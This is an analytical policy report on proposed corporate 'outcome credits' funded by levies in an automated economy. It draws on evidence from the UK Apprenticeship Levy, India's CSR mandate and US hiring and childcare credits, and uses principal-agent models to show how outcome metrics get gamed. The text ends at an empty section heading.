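# Corporate credits for funding human outcomes in a highly automated economy: how the metrics are gamed, captured and hollowed out

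## What outcome credits are and why automation has prompted the idea

An outcome credit is a reduction in a company's tax or levy that the company earns by paying for a measured improvement in people's lives, such as a homeless person settled in a home, a patient in better health or a child who has learned to read. The company pays a provider, for example a charity, a clinic or an automated tutoring service, to do the work. Once somebody has confirmed the result, the government takes the agreed sum off the company's bill.

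Tax credits for companies are decades old, and governments have long paid some contractors by results. Combining the two is still only a proposal. It responds to the worry that if machines do most of the work, wages will shrink, and so will the income most people live on and much of the tax that pays for welfare.

### One credit, followed from the levy

Suppose a company owes a $10 million levy. The law lets it settle part of it by paying for outcomes, so it signs a contract with a provider that finds homes for homeless people. The company agrees to pay $10,000 for each person who still has a home twelve months after moving in.

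The provider takes on 1,000 people. About 750 of them are easy to help because they lost their homes recently, after a redundancy or a divorce, and mostly need a deposit and help with the forms. The other 250 are hard to help because years of sleeping rough, addiction or illness make it difficult for them to get a tenancy. The provider has to pay for deposits and caseworkers long before twelve months are up, so the company or an investor advances the money.

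A year later the provider counts 800 people still in their homes. A verifier from the tax authority or a private auditor checks that claim against tenancy records or visits a sample of addresses. The company then enters 800 × $10,000 = $8 million of credit on its tax return and pays the remaining $2 million in cash. If the claim proves false, the authority can take back the credit, a step called recapture.

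The contract pays for outcomes, not outputs. An output is a service delivered, such as a deposit paid or a caseworker's visit, and an outcome is a change in the person's life, in this case having a home a year later. Paying for outcomes is attractive because a provider can deliver many outputs without changing anybody's life. But outcomes take longer to appear, cost more to check, and have causes the provider does not control. For example, one of the 800 may have a home because a cousin had a spare room.

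The total of 800 does not show how many hard cases the provider housed. At least 50 must come from the hard group, since the easy group has only 750 members, but a provider that housed all 250 hard cases and 550 easy ones earns the company the same $8 million as one that housed every easy case and 50 hard ones. The total also does not show the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same 1,000 people without the service.

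### Why the credit is public money

The company in the example spends $10 million whether or not it uses the scheme. If it does, $8 million goes to the provider and $2 million to the treasury, instead of the whole sum going to the treasury. The government gives up a dollar of revenue for each dollar credited, so the public pays for the 800 outcomes, just as it would if a housing department bought them directly.

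The credit rate determines how the cost of the service is split. If a company owes a levy *L* and pays providers *P*, and the law credits a share *c* of that payment, the company's total outlay is *L* + (1 − *c*)*P* and the government gives up *cP*. In the example *c* is 1, so the company's outlay stays at *L* and the public bears the full cost. If *c* were one half, the company would spend $14 million in all and earn $4 million of credit, and the company and the government would share the cost equally.

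Economists call revenue given up in this way a tax expenditure. In the United States it usually gets less scrutiny than spending does, because a credit written into tax law can continue for years without the annual vote that most departments' budgets need. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. According to the same paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A credit against tax on profits would be worth nothing to such a company until it made a profit. An outcome credit aimed at AI developers would therefore need a levy on something they already have, such as revenue or usage.

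### What automation does to taxes and to welfare

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, chiefly income and payroll taxes, according to Ramzanali. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models what happens to that revenue if machines become able to do essentially all economically valuable work. In the model, owners of capital receive a share α of output and workers receive 1 − α. A wage tax cannot raise more than total wages, so it can raise at most a share 1 − α of output, and in practice it raises less because people work less as the tax rises. As α approaches one, that limit approaches zero.

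In a hypothetical economy where workers earn 60% of output and taxes take 30% of their pay, those taxes raise 18% of output. If the workers' share falls to 20%, the same rate raises 6%, while more people need support. Korinek and Lockwood do not treat such a fall as certain, since demand for some services that people provide may survive very capable machines. Automation's effect on jobs was also still small by spring 2026. *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was cutting about 16,000 US jobs a month, in a workforce of more than 150 million.

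OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the same fiscal argument in an April 2026 policy paper. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* quotes its warning that the erosion would put Social Security, Medicaid, food assistance (SNAP) and housing assistance at risk. Many Americans also get health insurance and a pension directly through their employer, so OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a plan to tie those benefits to the worker instead of the job.

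The worry is also political. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set out the argument that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed healthy, literate workers, and those workers could strike. On this argument, transfers may not last if nobody needs the workers. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because essentially every developed country already supports large groups whose labour the market values little, above all the elderly.

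These arguments support a levy much more than they support the credit. In the running example, the levy was meant to replace shrinking payroll tax revenue, but $8 million of the $10 million never reaches the treasury and so cannot pay for pensions. A government that only wanted to replace the lost revenue would collect the whole levy and spend it on services or cash payments. The case for the credit also depends on a claim made by supporters of payment by results, that providers who earn money only when lives improve will achieve more with $8 million than a public department would.

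### What the proposals of 2026 contain

Two American bills would tax AI companies and have the government spend the money. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 6 August, and it was sent to committee. It would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever tax is larger. Tokens are the small units of text in which AI companies meter use. Casar argues in The American Prospect that taxing them is workable because the companies already count them to charge their largest customers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives starting rates of 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is at or below 5%, with the rates rising as unemployment rises. At 3%, a company with about $333 million in AI revenue would owe $10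 million, the same amount as in the example.

The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration. According to Rep. Greg Casar's office, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), it would create jobs in fields such as house-building and child care through grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions. Korinek and Lockwood would object to part of the tax. They argue that as long as humans remain the main consumers, a token tax should fall only on final use, because taxing what businesses buy distorts production. Casar's office wants some of that distortion, because it says the tax would help offset a tax break that companies now get for automating jobs. The disagreement is limited, since Korinek and Lockwood study taxes as a source of revenue and don't consider their use in steering behaviour.

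Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona followed in September with the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would create a dedicated federal trust fund, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). After a first appropriation of $30 billion, three new taxes on digital advertising, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms would finance the fund, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The fund would pay for routes into jobs that depend on human judgement and presence, and would raise unemployment benefit to at least 75% of former wages for 26 weeks. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

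Other proposals would reward employers, and OpenAI's paper combines rewards with taxes. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, quotes its suggestion of higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and possibly on automated labour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* adds that the paper would give firms wage-linked incentives to retain and retrain workers, modelled on the existing research and development credit. The paper doesn't specify a corporate tax rate, and OpenAI's web page for it, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Lichtenberg quotes, dismissed the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

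Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argues that governments should "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" of such measures, because productivity gains will probably offset them. If job losses prove large and permanent, he would move on to long-term income support, which taxes on the relevant companies could finance. The company's own framework, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties the response to the severity of the disruption, with incentives to retain and redeploy staff at around 5% unemployment and basic income only at unprecedented levels.

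Two bills would reward employers through tax credits. The *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), before the U.S. Congress, would credit 30% of a company's spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The Investing in American Workers Act, summarised by Sen. Warner's office (2025), would credit 20% of any increase in training expenditure on workers earning $96,000 or less. Both pay for outputs, so a company would earn the credit for money spent on a qualifying course even if its staff learned nothing.

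The closest proposal to an outcome credit is a "redeployment tax credit", which Traders Union's *U.S. tech giants face calls to share AI gains with workers* describes second-hand from an opinion piece. A token tax, compute tax or corporate surtax would fund a credit of up to 75% of training costs and up to 50% of first-year wages, with a form of recapture for employers who break their commitments to workers. But employers would earn the credit for spending on training and wages rather than for outcomes. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, links funding to outcomes more closely. It would support training "connected to measurable outcomes" and recover misused funds, but through grants rather than credits against a levy.

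None of these proposals contains a full outcome credit. Among broader surveys, Ramzanali's 34 ways to tax AI do not include one, and Trammell and Ho's comparison of plans for sharing wealth after human-level AI covers cash, public services, capital accounts and state investment funds, but not outcome credits. Some of the parts already exist. Corporate tax credits with conditions and recapture are in American law, and contracts that pay per verified outcome operate in several countries. The levies on AI use in these proposals are only bills and suggestions. A levy that falls by a fixed sum for each life measurably improved would link these parts, but it is hypothetical, as are markets in which AI systems would deliver and verify the outcomes.

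### Where the evidence comes from

No outcome credit scheme is operating, so the evidence has to come from three similar kinds of scheme. One is the social impact bond, in which private investors pay for a service first and a government or charity repays them with a return if the agreed outcomes occur. The first such bond, launched in 2010, financed work with men leaving Peterborough prison in England, and evaluators have since studied many others.

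Those bonds are one form of payment by results, a term for any contract that ties some or all of a provider's pay to measured results. Governments have used payment by results on a much larger scale than the bonds, notably in programmes that pay contractors for getting unemployed people into lasting jobs.

The Low-Income Housing Tax Credit (LIHTC), which Congress created in 1986, gives investors a federal tax credit for funding rental housing that must stay affordable for a set period. Its record includes decades of audits and fraud cases, and it is the only one of the three that companies fund with tax they would otherwise owe.

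LIHTC rewards spending, subject to conditions. An investor earns the credit because a building exists, its rents stay under a limit and its tenants' incomes qualified when they moved in. The amount of the credit does not depend on whether those tenants end up healthier or would have found a decent flat anyway. The housing credit is therefore evidence of how investors, intermediaries and tax authorities respond to a credit and its rules. Evidence of what happens when payment depends on each measured outcome has to come from the bonds and the results contracts, where the payer is usually a government department spending its own budget.

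## How companies behave when they can spend a levy themselves

In the running example, the company spends $8 million of its $10 million levy on a service it had never bought before. It could instead pay the whole levy in cash, look for the cheapest outcomes that qualify, or claim the credit for work it already pays for. Companies in Britain, India and the United States have faced similar choices under four schemes. None of the four pays for outcomes, but in each one companies decide how to use money that a government would otherwise collect or has told them to spend.

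### How a credit can buy nothing new

Suppose the company already gives $3 million a year to a housing charity whose results meet the scheme's rules. The credit rate *c* is still 1.

| What the company does | Its total outlay | Cash to the treasury | Its spending on housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims no credit | $13 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| Buys $3 million of new outcomes | $13 million | $7 million | $6 million |
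| Claims for its existing $3 million | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |

If the company buys new outcomes, $3 million moves from the treasury into housing. If it relabels an existing donation, the treasury loses $3 million, the company keeps the money, and no additional people are housed. In both cases the company files the same accurate claim for 300 people housed at $10,000 each.

Lowering the credit rate does not remove the incentive to relabel existing spending. At a credit rate of *c*, new spending of *P* costs the company (1 − *c*)*P* after the credit, while relabelling *P* of existing spending saves it *cP*, so relabelling always leaves the company better off by *P*. At a rate of one half, for example, $3 million of new outcomes costs the company $1.5 million and relabelling $3 million of existing spending saves it $1.5 million, a difference of $3 million.

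A company's incentive to fund cheap outcomes depends on how the law sets the credit. The company gains nothing from a low price if the credit equals what it paid. But if the law allows a fixed $10,000 for each person housed and a provider will do the work for $6,000, the company keeps $4,000 each time and has a reason to prefer the people who cost least to house.

### Britain's Apprenticeship Levy

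Since April 2017, UK employers have paid an Apprenticeship Levy of 0.5% of their annual pay bill above £3 million, so a firm with a £23 million pay bill pays £100,000. In England the money goes into an online account, and the firm can spend it on training apprentices. Until August 2026 the government added 10%, and money left in the account expired after 24 months. Approved apprenticeships run from school-leaver level to master's level, and existing staff can take them. For a firm with unspent levy money, this works like a credit with *c* slightly above 1.

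Many employers used the apprenticeship levy to fund training they already ran. FM Business Daily's *New research highlights need to reclaim apprenticeships for young people* (2024) reports a survey by the CIPD, the professional body for human-resources managers, in which 54% of levy-paying organisations admitted converting existing training into apprenticeships to claim back their allowance. CIPD's *Apprenticeship levy* reports that Ofsted, the education inspectorate, warned that employers were rebadging graduate schemes as apprenticeships, and that the National Audit Office reported the same practice.

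The survey counts firms rather than spending, and estimates of the spending depend on what counts as a proper apprenticeship. In 2020 the think tank EDSK put spending on relabelled training at £1.2 billion, Tes reported. That figure included £448 million for degree-level programmes, some of which may have been new training. The Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025) counts £430 million of levy money spent in 2023–24 on apprentices who already had a degree. The master's-level "senior leader" course is the clearest case of money going to established staff. Of the 7,140 people who started it that year, 7,070 were 25 or older, according to Skills England's *Evidence on defunding of level 7 apprenticeships* (2026). The median salary a year after finishing the course was £67,000.

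The main statistical evaluation, *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes* (Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues, 2021), is more favourable to the levy. It compared levy-paying firms with similar firms that did not pay, before the levy (2015/16) and after it (2018/19). Apprenticeship starts across England fell from about 500,000 to 390,000 a year, but they held up better in levy-paying firms. Among firms near the levy threshold, starts as a share of the workforce rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group, from a base of about 1% for lower-level apprenticeships. Other training did not fall.

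That last result does not rule out relabelling, because the records behind it cover only publicly funded training. If a firm turned a management course it used to fund itself into an apprenticeship, the data would show a new apprentice but no drop in other training. Firms outside the levy may also have wanted more apprentices than the government had money to fund, which would make levy payers look better by comparison.

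Employers told Skills England that many of them would not keep funding master's-level apprenticeships at the same scale without the levy. If so, the levy led to some training that would not otherwise have happened. But ministers were then deciding whether to withdraw the subsidy, so employers had a reason to say this.

The government is still turning the scheme into a Growth and Skills Levy, according to a written answer by the minister Lilian Greenwood on 12 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Growth and Skills Levy*, 2026). In January the government stopped funding master's-level apprenticeships for most new starters older than 21. According to its factsheet, *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), it ended the 10% top-up in August and shortened the expiry period for new funds to 12 months. In September it withdrew funding from 16 courses, after finding that employers used some courses mainly as professional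 development for established staff.

Other parts of the reform may work against that aim. A firm with only a year to use its money will find it easiest to convert existing courses. Levy payers can also now buy short courses for existing employees, in subjects such as AI leadership and welding. When the Labour Party recommitted to its plan to open the levy to other training, the IFS warned in *Labour's growth and skills levy would give more flexibility* that the levy could end up paying for courses employers would have bought anyway. Ministers also plan to make employers pay 25% of older apprentices' training costs, according to Camden (2026) in *Employers face paying more for training older apprentices*. If that applied to levy money, it would lower *c* to 0.75, making relabelling less profitable but still far cheaper than new training.

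### India's 2% rule

Since the financial year ending in March 2015, India has expected its larger companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which covers social causes such as education, health and poverty relief. The rule applies to any company with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), and to others with large sales or net worth. It is not a tax, and under the original law a company that spent less only had to explain why.

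Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found usable figures for 55 of the 100 largest firms, which had to disclose this spending a year before the rule took effect. The 45 firms that had been spending less than 2% of profit raised their average from about 0.8% to 1.5%, while the ten that had already met the target cut theirs from about 2.7% to 2.2%. The first group increased its spending by 8.5 billion rupees and the second cut its spending by 3.4 billion, which offset two-fifths of the increase.

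Ten firms are a small group, and the rule covered every large firm, so none could serve as a comparison. Dharmapala and Khanna therefore checked whether firms were drifting back towards the average, a little over 1%. If so, firms that had spent between 1% and 2% would have cut back, but they spent more. By 2015 many firms had clustered at 2%. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, likewise found that companies that had given voluntarily before the rule gave less after it. An Indian executive quoted by Columbia Business School said that boards now ask of a project, "does it count as CSR".

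Some companies may also have relabelled marketing as the required spending. When the government announced the rule in August 2010, shares in firms just above the profit threshold fell by about 3% relative to firms just below it. Dharmapala and Khanna found that the fall was concentrated in firms that did no advertising, perhaps because firms with marketing budgets could count some of that money towards the requirement at little cost. In the rule's first year, the companies under it also became less likely to advertise. However, the share-price result is only marginally significant, and Rajgopal and Tantri found that companies that had previously given voluntarily advertised more, probably to win back the reputation their giving used to earn them.

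Total spending still rose, and some of it reached people. Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu (2021) estimate in *Regulation-induced CSR* that each million rupees (roughly $15,000) of education spending under the rule led to 49 more pupils enrolled and two more teachers.

### The Work Opportunity Tax Credit

The Work Opportunity Tax Credit (WOTC), which Congress created in 1996, rewarded US employers for hiring people from disadvantaged groups, most of them recipients of food assistance (SNAP). An employer could claim 25% of a worker's first $6,000 in wages if the worker stayed for 120 hours, and 40% after 400 hours, for a usual maximum of $2,400.

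An earlier credit ended in 1994 after complaints that employers collected it for people they would have hired anyway. To try to prevent this under the Work Opportunity Tax Credit (WOTC), Congress required employers to sign a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the applicant had supplied the eligibility details by the day of the job offer.

Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver, in *Hiring Subsidies for the Disadvantaged*, tested the result with Wisconsin records covering 13 million people. Until 2007 only SNAP recipients aged 18 to 24 qualified. Congress then raised the upper limit to 39, and the economists compared how hiring changed for recipients who became eligible, such as 39-year-olds, and those who did not, such as 42-year-olds. They also compared people on either side of the age limits, studied a 2017 switch to online claims, and followed individual firms as they began to use the credit.

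All four methods showed that employers claimed the credit when they could but were no more likely to hire people who qualified. Any rise in the hiring rate was at most about 0.2 percentage points, and earnings did not rise either. Jain and colleagues estimate that 97% of the subsidised hires would have happened without the credit, and cannot rule out 100%. Firms received an average of $1,098 per approved hire, so if the 97% estimate is right, the public paid about $36,600 for each additional hire. Half of the Wisconsin money went to 48 firms.

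The only earlier attempt to measure the credit's causal effect had a more favourable result. In a 2008 study of about 3,500 welfare recipients, Sarah Hamersma found that eligibility raised employment by 5.9 percentage points in the short run, but not in the long run. She compared people who had left welfare after six to eight months with people who had stayed for nine or more, and those groups may differ in other ways. The Wisconsin age limits give a cleaner test, but only for SNAP recipients in one state. TaxProf Blog's *Does the Work Opportunity Tax Credit Actually Work?* cites another study that found gains for disabled veterans.

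Jain and colleagues also studied recruitment at 170 firms that used the credit. Fewer than a fifth of the firms' job applications asked for the information needed to tell whether someone qualified, and many firms that did ask kept the answers from hiring managers. Hiring professionals said they feared discrimination lawsuits. A company could therefore sign the declaration truthfully even if the person who chose the worker knew nothing about the credit.

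The Work Opportunity Tax Credit expired on 31 December 2025. The D.C. Department of Employment Services' *Work Opportunity Tax Credit* describes it as on hiatus, and states may not certify new claims. Congress had not revived it by July 2026, according to the trade publication Staffing Hub (2026).

### The childcare credit that few companies claimed

Section 45F of the US tax code, in force since 2002, gives employers a credit for providing childcare to their staff. Until the end of 2025, it covered 25% of the cost of a childcare facility, up to $150,000 a year. Congress's tax estimators expected employers to claim about $1.4 billion in the first ten years. *Employer-Provided Child Care Credit* (US Government Accountability Office, 2022) estimates that between 169 and 278 corporations claimed it in 2016, for a total of $16 million to $19 million.

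In GAO's worked example, a company that spends $1 million on a childcare centre pays $790,000 after the ordinary tax deduction, or $671,500 with the credit. The $118,500 saving is a small incentive to start running a nursery, which requires a building and years of operating costs. The groups GAO interviewed also said that many employers had never heard of the credit and that small firms lacked the space and enough parents to use it.

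Congress enlarged the credit in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. From 2026 the rate is 40% and the cap is $500,000, while small businesses get a 50% rate and a $600,000 cap. By GAO's method, the same centre would now cost the company $474,000. Companies will not file their returns for 2026 until 2027, so nobody yet knows how many will respond.

### The case for letting companies choose

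Supporters of company choice say that companies know what people need, can act faster than a government department, and will defend a scheme they control. The economist Raghuram Rajan makes the first of these arguments about retraining in *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, published in Chicago Booth Review in September 2026. He proposes a tax on the AI tokens a firm uses and a training credit that the firm might be allowed to use only against that tax. The firm could use a third of the credit for each year the trained worker stays in a job, with any employer. This credit is closer to an outcome credit than the redeployment credit described earlier, because it depends partly on what happens to the worker.

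British employers did know things that officials did not. Law firms, for instance, told Skills England that apprenticeships brought in solicitors from a wider range of backgrounds. But what employers knew about was their own businesses, and this led many of them to train established staff. Apprentices were once half as likely to come from the least deprived areas as from the most deprived, but since the levy and the reforms that came with it they have become equally likely to come from either, according to Learning and Work Institute's *Flex and match* (2025). A software company's knowledge of its own business would not help it choose a homelessness service. Dharmapala and Khanna defend company spending more narrowly, arguing that it may beat public spending where officials are corrupt or cannot tell which providers are good. The school results from India are consistent with that, but they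 do not show what the state would have achieved with the same money.

Companies have responded to these schemes at different speeds. In India, the share of affected companies that reported any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points in the first year. In 2018/19, employers in England paid almost £2.4 billion into the levy and spent £716 million of levy money on training, although they had two years to use each deposit. The childcare credit had fewer than 300 corporate users after 15 years.

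Political support is the best-documented of the three advantages, but it does little for the people a scheme is meant to help. WOTC has survived at least six lapses. Bloomberg Tax's *Grocers, Retailers Press Congress to Save Employment Tax Credit* (2025) reported that more than 200 businesses and trade associations urged Congress to extend and expand the credit shortly before the latest lapse. A sponsor of the bill to extend and expand it called it "a proven tool", according to PBS Wisconsin. Employers have a strong reason to lobby for the credit if nearly all the money goes to them for hires they would have made anyway.

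### Relabelling and low take-up

The Work Opportunity Tax Credit (WOTC) was widely claimed but changed almost no hiring decisions, while few companies claimed the childcare credit. Approved WOTC hires grew sixfold, to 2.5 million in 2022, and the programme cost more than $2 billion a year. The childcare credit cost about $20 million in 2020. WOTC's failure is harder to notice because it doesn't show up in the number of claims.

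Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What we know about the federal employer-provided child care credit* argues that, because few companies claimed the credit, new claims under a larger one would mostly come from new centres. Heavy use would have suggested that companies were being paid for what they already did. The argument is plausible for companies that start claiming, but a larger credit also pays existing users more. GAO's figures for 2018 show around 150 corporations reporting about $150 million of facility costs, or roughly $1 million each. A company with a centre of that size used to hit the $150,000 cap and can now claim $400,000 without adding any places.

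Under a levy, relabelling loses the treasury money, but low uptake of the credit does not. If no company claimed the outcome credit, the treasury would still collect the full $10 million and could spend it on housing. If the company covered its whole levy by relabelling, the treasury would collect nothing, even though a verifier who visited every address would find that every outcome was real.

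## How the outcome measure and its price are set

Before a verifier can confirm that 800 people have homes, somebody has to decide what counts as having a home and what each one is worth. In the running example, the government's goal might be that homeless people lead settled lives. Nobody can count settled lives, so the officials who write the scheme count tenancies instead, and set a threshold of twelve months and a price of $10,000. Each of these choices leaves something out. The provider earns the full $10,000 for a tenant who is ill and alone in a damp flat after a year, but nothing for a man who keeps a room for eleven months after ten years on the street.

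### A rate card

A rate card is a published list of prices, one for each outcome. Social Finance, a nonprofit that designs contracts using rate cards, traces the approach to Britain's Innovation Fund. But New York City had earlier paid welfare-to-work contractors for placing people in jobs and keeping them there for 90 and 180 days.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran the Innovation Fund from 2012 to 2015. This £30 million pilot of ten social impact bonds for disadvantaged people aged 14 and over paid only for outcomes. The £16 million Youth Engagement Fund followed in 2015 with four more bonds. The main prices below come from DWP (2016), an evaluation of the Innovation Fund by the consultancy Insite Research, and from Ronicle and Smith (2020), *Youth Engagement Fund Evaluation*. The Innovation Fund prices are maximums.

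| Outcome for one young person | Innovation Fund, round one | Innovation Fund, round two | Youth Engagement Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better attitude to school | none | £700 | £400 |
| Better attendance | £1,300 | £1,400 | £1,400 |
| Better behaviour | £800 | £1,300 | £1,100 |
| Entry-level qualification (below GCSE) | none | £900 | £1,000 |
| First level 1 qualification | £700 | £1,100 | £1,500 |
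| First level 2 qualification | £2,200 | £3,300 | £3,900 |
| First level 3 qualification | £3,300 | £5,100 | £2,700 |
| First job | £2,600 | £3,500 | £3,400 |
| Job kept for 26 weeks | £1,000 | £2,000 | £1,900 |
| Most DWP would pay for one person | £8,200 | £11,700 | £11,800 |

All three lists were meant to get young people into work and keep them off benefits. The government said in the *Youth Engagement Fund prospectus* that tracking who ended up in a job could take years, so it would pay for "proxy intermediate outcome measures" such as less truancy and better literacy.

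LittleSis' *Truancy As Impact Metric* reproduces the round-one card, under which a letter from a teacher was enough to prove better behaviour. For attendance, the pupil had to stop being a persistent truant, someone who misses more than 10% of school days. The project could therefore earn £1,300 for a pupil whose absence fell from 12% to 9%, but nothing for one whose absence fell from 40% to 15%.

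The Fair Chance Fund, another British scheme, paid for getting young homeless people into housing and jobs. *Tariff Structure, Metrics and Evidence Requirements*, issued by DCLG, then the housing department, counted a tenancy, a hostel place, a mobile home, a boat, or their own bedroom at a friend's or relative's house as a home. Employment counted as full-time from 16 hours a week. The fund also paid for up to three assessments of each client's needs, whatever the assessments found, so part of this outcome contract paid for outputs.

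### Savings, costs and bids

Prices can start from what the government expects to save. DWP's *Innovation Fund Key facts* bases the £11,700 limit on three years of benefit savings. Officials did the same for the Youth Engagement Fund, estimating that keeping one young person in education or work would save £11,800 over three years. They then priced each outcome by how closely it was linked to the chance of ending up in neither.

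Basing prices on savings works less well when the goal is not mainly to save money. DCLG could not work out a clear saving for young homeless people with serious problems. It cited research that put the lifetime cost of a young person outside education and work at well over £100,000, and took this as a sign that its tariffs were modest. It based the tariffs on earlier schemes and on talks with charities and investors.

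In practice, prices seem to depend more on cost than on savings. In a survey of 17 practitioners by Shiva, Matsu and colleagues (*Innovative financing mechanisms for levelling up social outcomes*, 2022), 80% of respondents saw cost as the main driver of outcome prices, with the payer's budget as a cap. The survey is very small, but its result fits the Fair Chance Fund's experience. But cost varies from person to person. If the provider in the running example spends $6,000 on each of the 750 easy cases and $20,000 on each of the 250 hard ones, its average is $9,500. A price of $10,000 covers that average, yet the provider still loses $10,000 on every hard case, which gives it a reason to choose easy ones.

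Governments can also set prices by having providers compete. DWP awarded the Innovation Fund contracts through competitive bidding, and DCLG invited bidders to offer discounts on most of its tariffs. A low bid may come from an efficient provider or from one that plans to choose people who are easier to help, and the government can't tell which from the price alone. Under an outcome credit with a rate of 1, the government would have to run the bidding itself, because companies would get back all they paid and have no reason to negotiate a lower price.

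### What a partial measure costs

Economists have a simple model of how a provider responds to a measure that captures only part of the goal. Suppose the provider can put effort *e₁* into finding people homes and *e₂* into improving their health, at a total cost to itself of ½(*e₁*² + *e₂*²). The public values the result at *f·e* = *f₁e₁* + *f₂e₂*. The contract can pay only on a measure, *g·e* = *g₁e₁* + *g₂e₂*, at a rate of *b* per unit.

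The provider adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at *e₁* = *bg₁* and *e₂* = *bg₂*. The payment only moves money from one party to the other, so the net gain is the value of the result minus the cost of the effort:

*b*(*f·g*) − ½*b*²(*g·g*)

In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) shows that the best rate is *b* = (*f·g*)/(*g·g*), which gives a net gain of ½(*f·g*)²/(*g·g*). A contract that could pay directly for the goal would give ½(*f·f*).

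Suppose the public values homes and health equally, so *f* = (1, 1), but the contract counts only homes, so *g* = (1, 0). The best rate is 1. The provider puts one unit of effort into homes and none into health, producing a value of 1 at a cost of ½. A contract that paid for both would produce a value of 2 at a cost of 1, so the net gain is ½ instead of 1. At a rate of 2, the provider works twice as hard on homes, but its effort costs as much as the homes are worth, so the net gain falls to zero and health still gets nothing.

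The loss is larger if the provider can raise the measure without doing any good. Let *e₁* be real help with keeping a home and *e₂* be gaming, such as keeping tenancies open on paper after the tenants have left. The public values only the help, so *f* = (1, 0), but gaming raises the count twice as fast, so *g* = (1, 2). The best rate falls to 0.2.

| Rate *b* | Real value | Measured result | Cost of effort | Net gain |
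|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The attainable gain is ½, so even the best rate achieves only a fifth of it. Above a rate of 0.4, the public would be better off with no incentive. The measured result rises all the way down the table, so a payer who watched only the measure would think higher prices were working.

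A government that sets its price equal to its expected saving in effect chooses a rate of 1. That rate is right in the example of homes and health but disastrous in the example of gaming. To tell which case it faces, the government needs to know what else a provider could do to move the measure, which estimates of savings do not show. British government guidance, *Social Outcomes Partnerships and the Life Chances Fund* (2026), advises against these contracts when nobody can clearly measure the outcomes.

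### When tasks compete for attention

In this version of the model, working harder on homes does not make work on health any harder. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which founded this line of research, mostly assumes instead that tasks draw on the same limited attention, so rewarding one takes effort away from the others. It shows that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for results, even when good measures of some results exist. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding any of them.

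Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the tested skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating the work, with strong incentives for the person who does the measurable tasks and fixed pay for the person who does the rest. A homelessness scheme could pay one provider per tenancy and give another a grant for health care. The drawback is that a homeless person then has two caseworkers, and the evaluation of the Innovation Fund found that young people valued their relationship with a single key worker above everything else.

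The problem is smaller when the provider cares about the unmeasured work. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), a theoretical paper about companies, concludes that when one goal is harder to measure, it can be best to appoint a manager biased towards that goal. The owner can then strongly reward the better-measured goal without harming the other. In the example of homes and health, a charity whose staff would put one unit of effort into health without being paid for it recovers the whole missing half. The argument favours providers with a mission of their own, but only if the payer can recognise them.

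The economist George Baker, who developed the theory of distorted measures in papers from 1992 and 2002, described a different problem. In his 1992 model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, a measure tracks the goal well on some occasions and badly on others, and the agent puts effort into the wrong occasions. For example, a caseworker may know which tenant is two weeks short of the twelve months and which one most needs a visit.

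Baker also argued that a measure can correlate closely with a goal and still be a poor basis for pay. Gibbons illustrates this with a firm's accounting earnings and its share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, but a manager rewarded for earnings has reason to neglect work that pays off later. Similarly, homelessness and ill health may both fall in a boom, but that would not mean that paying for tenancies improves anyone's health.

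### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

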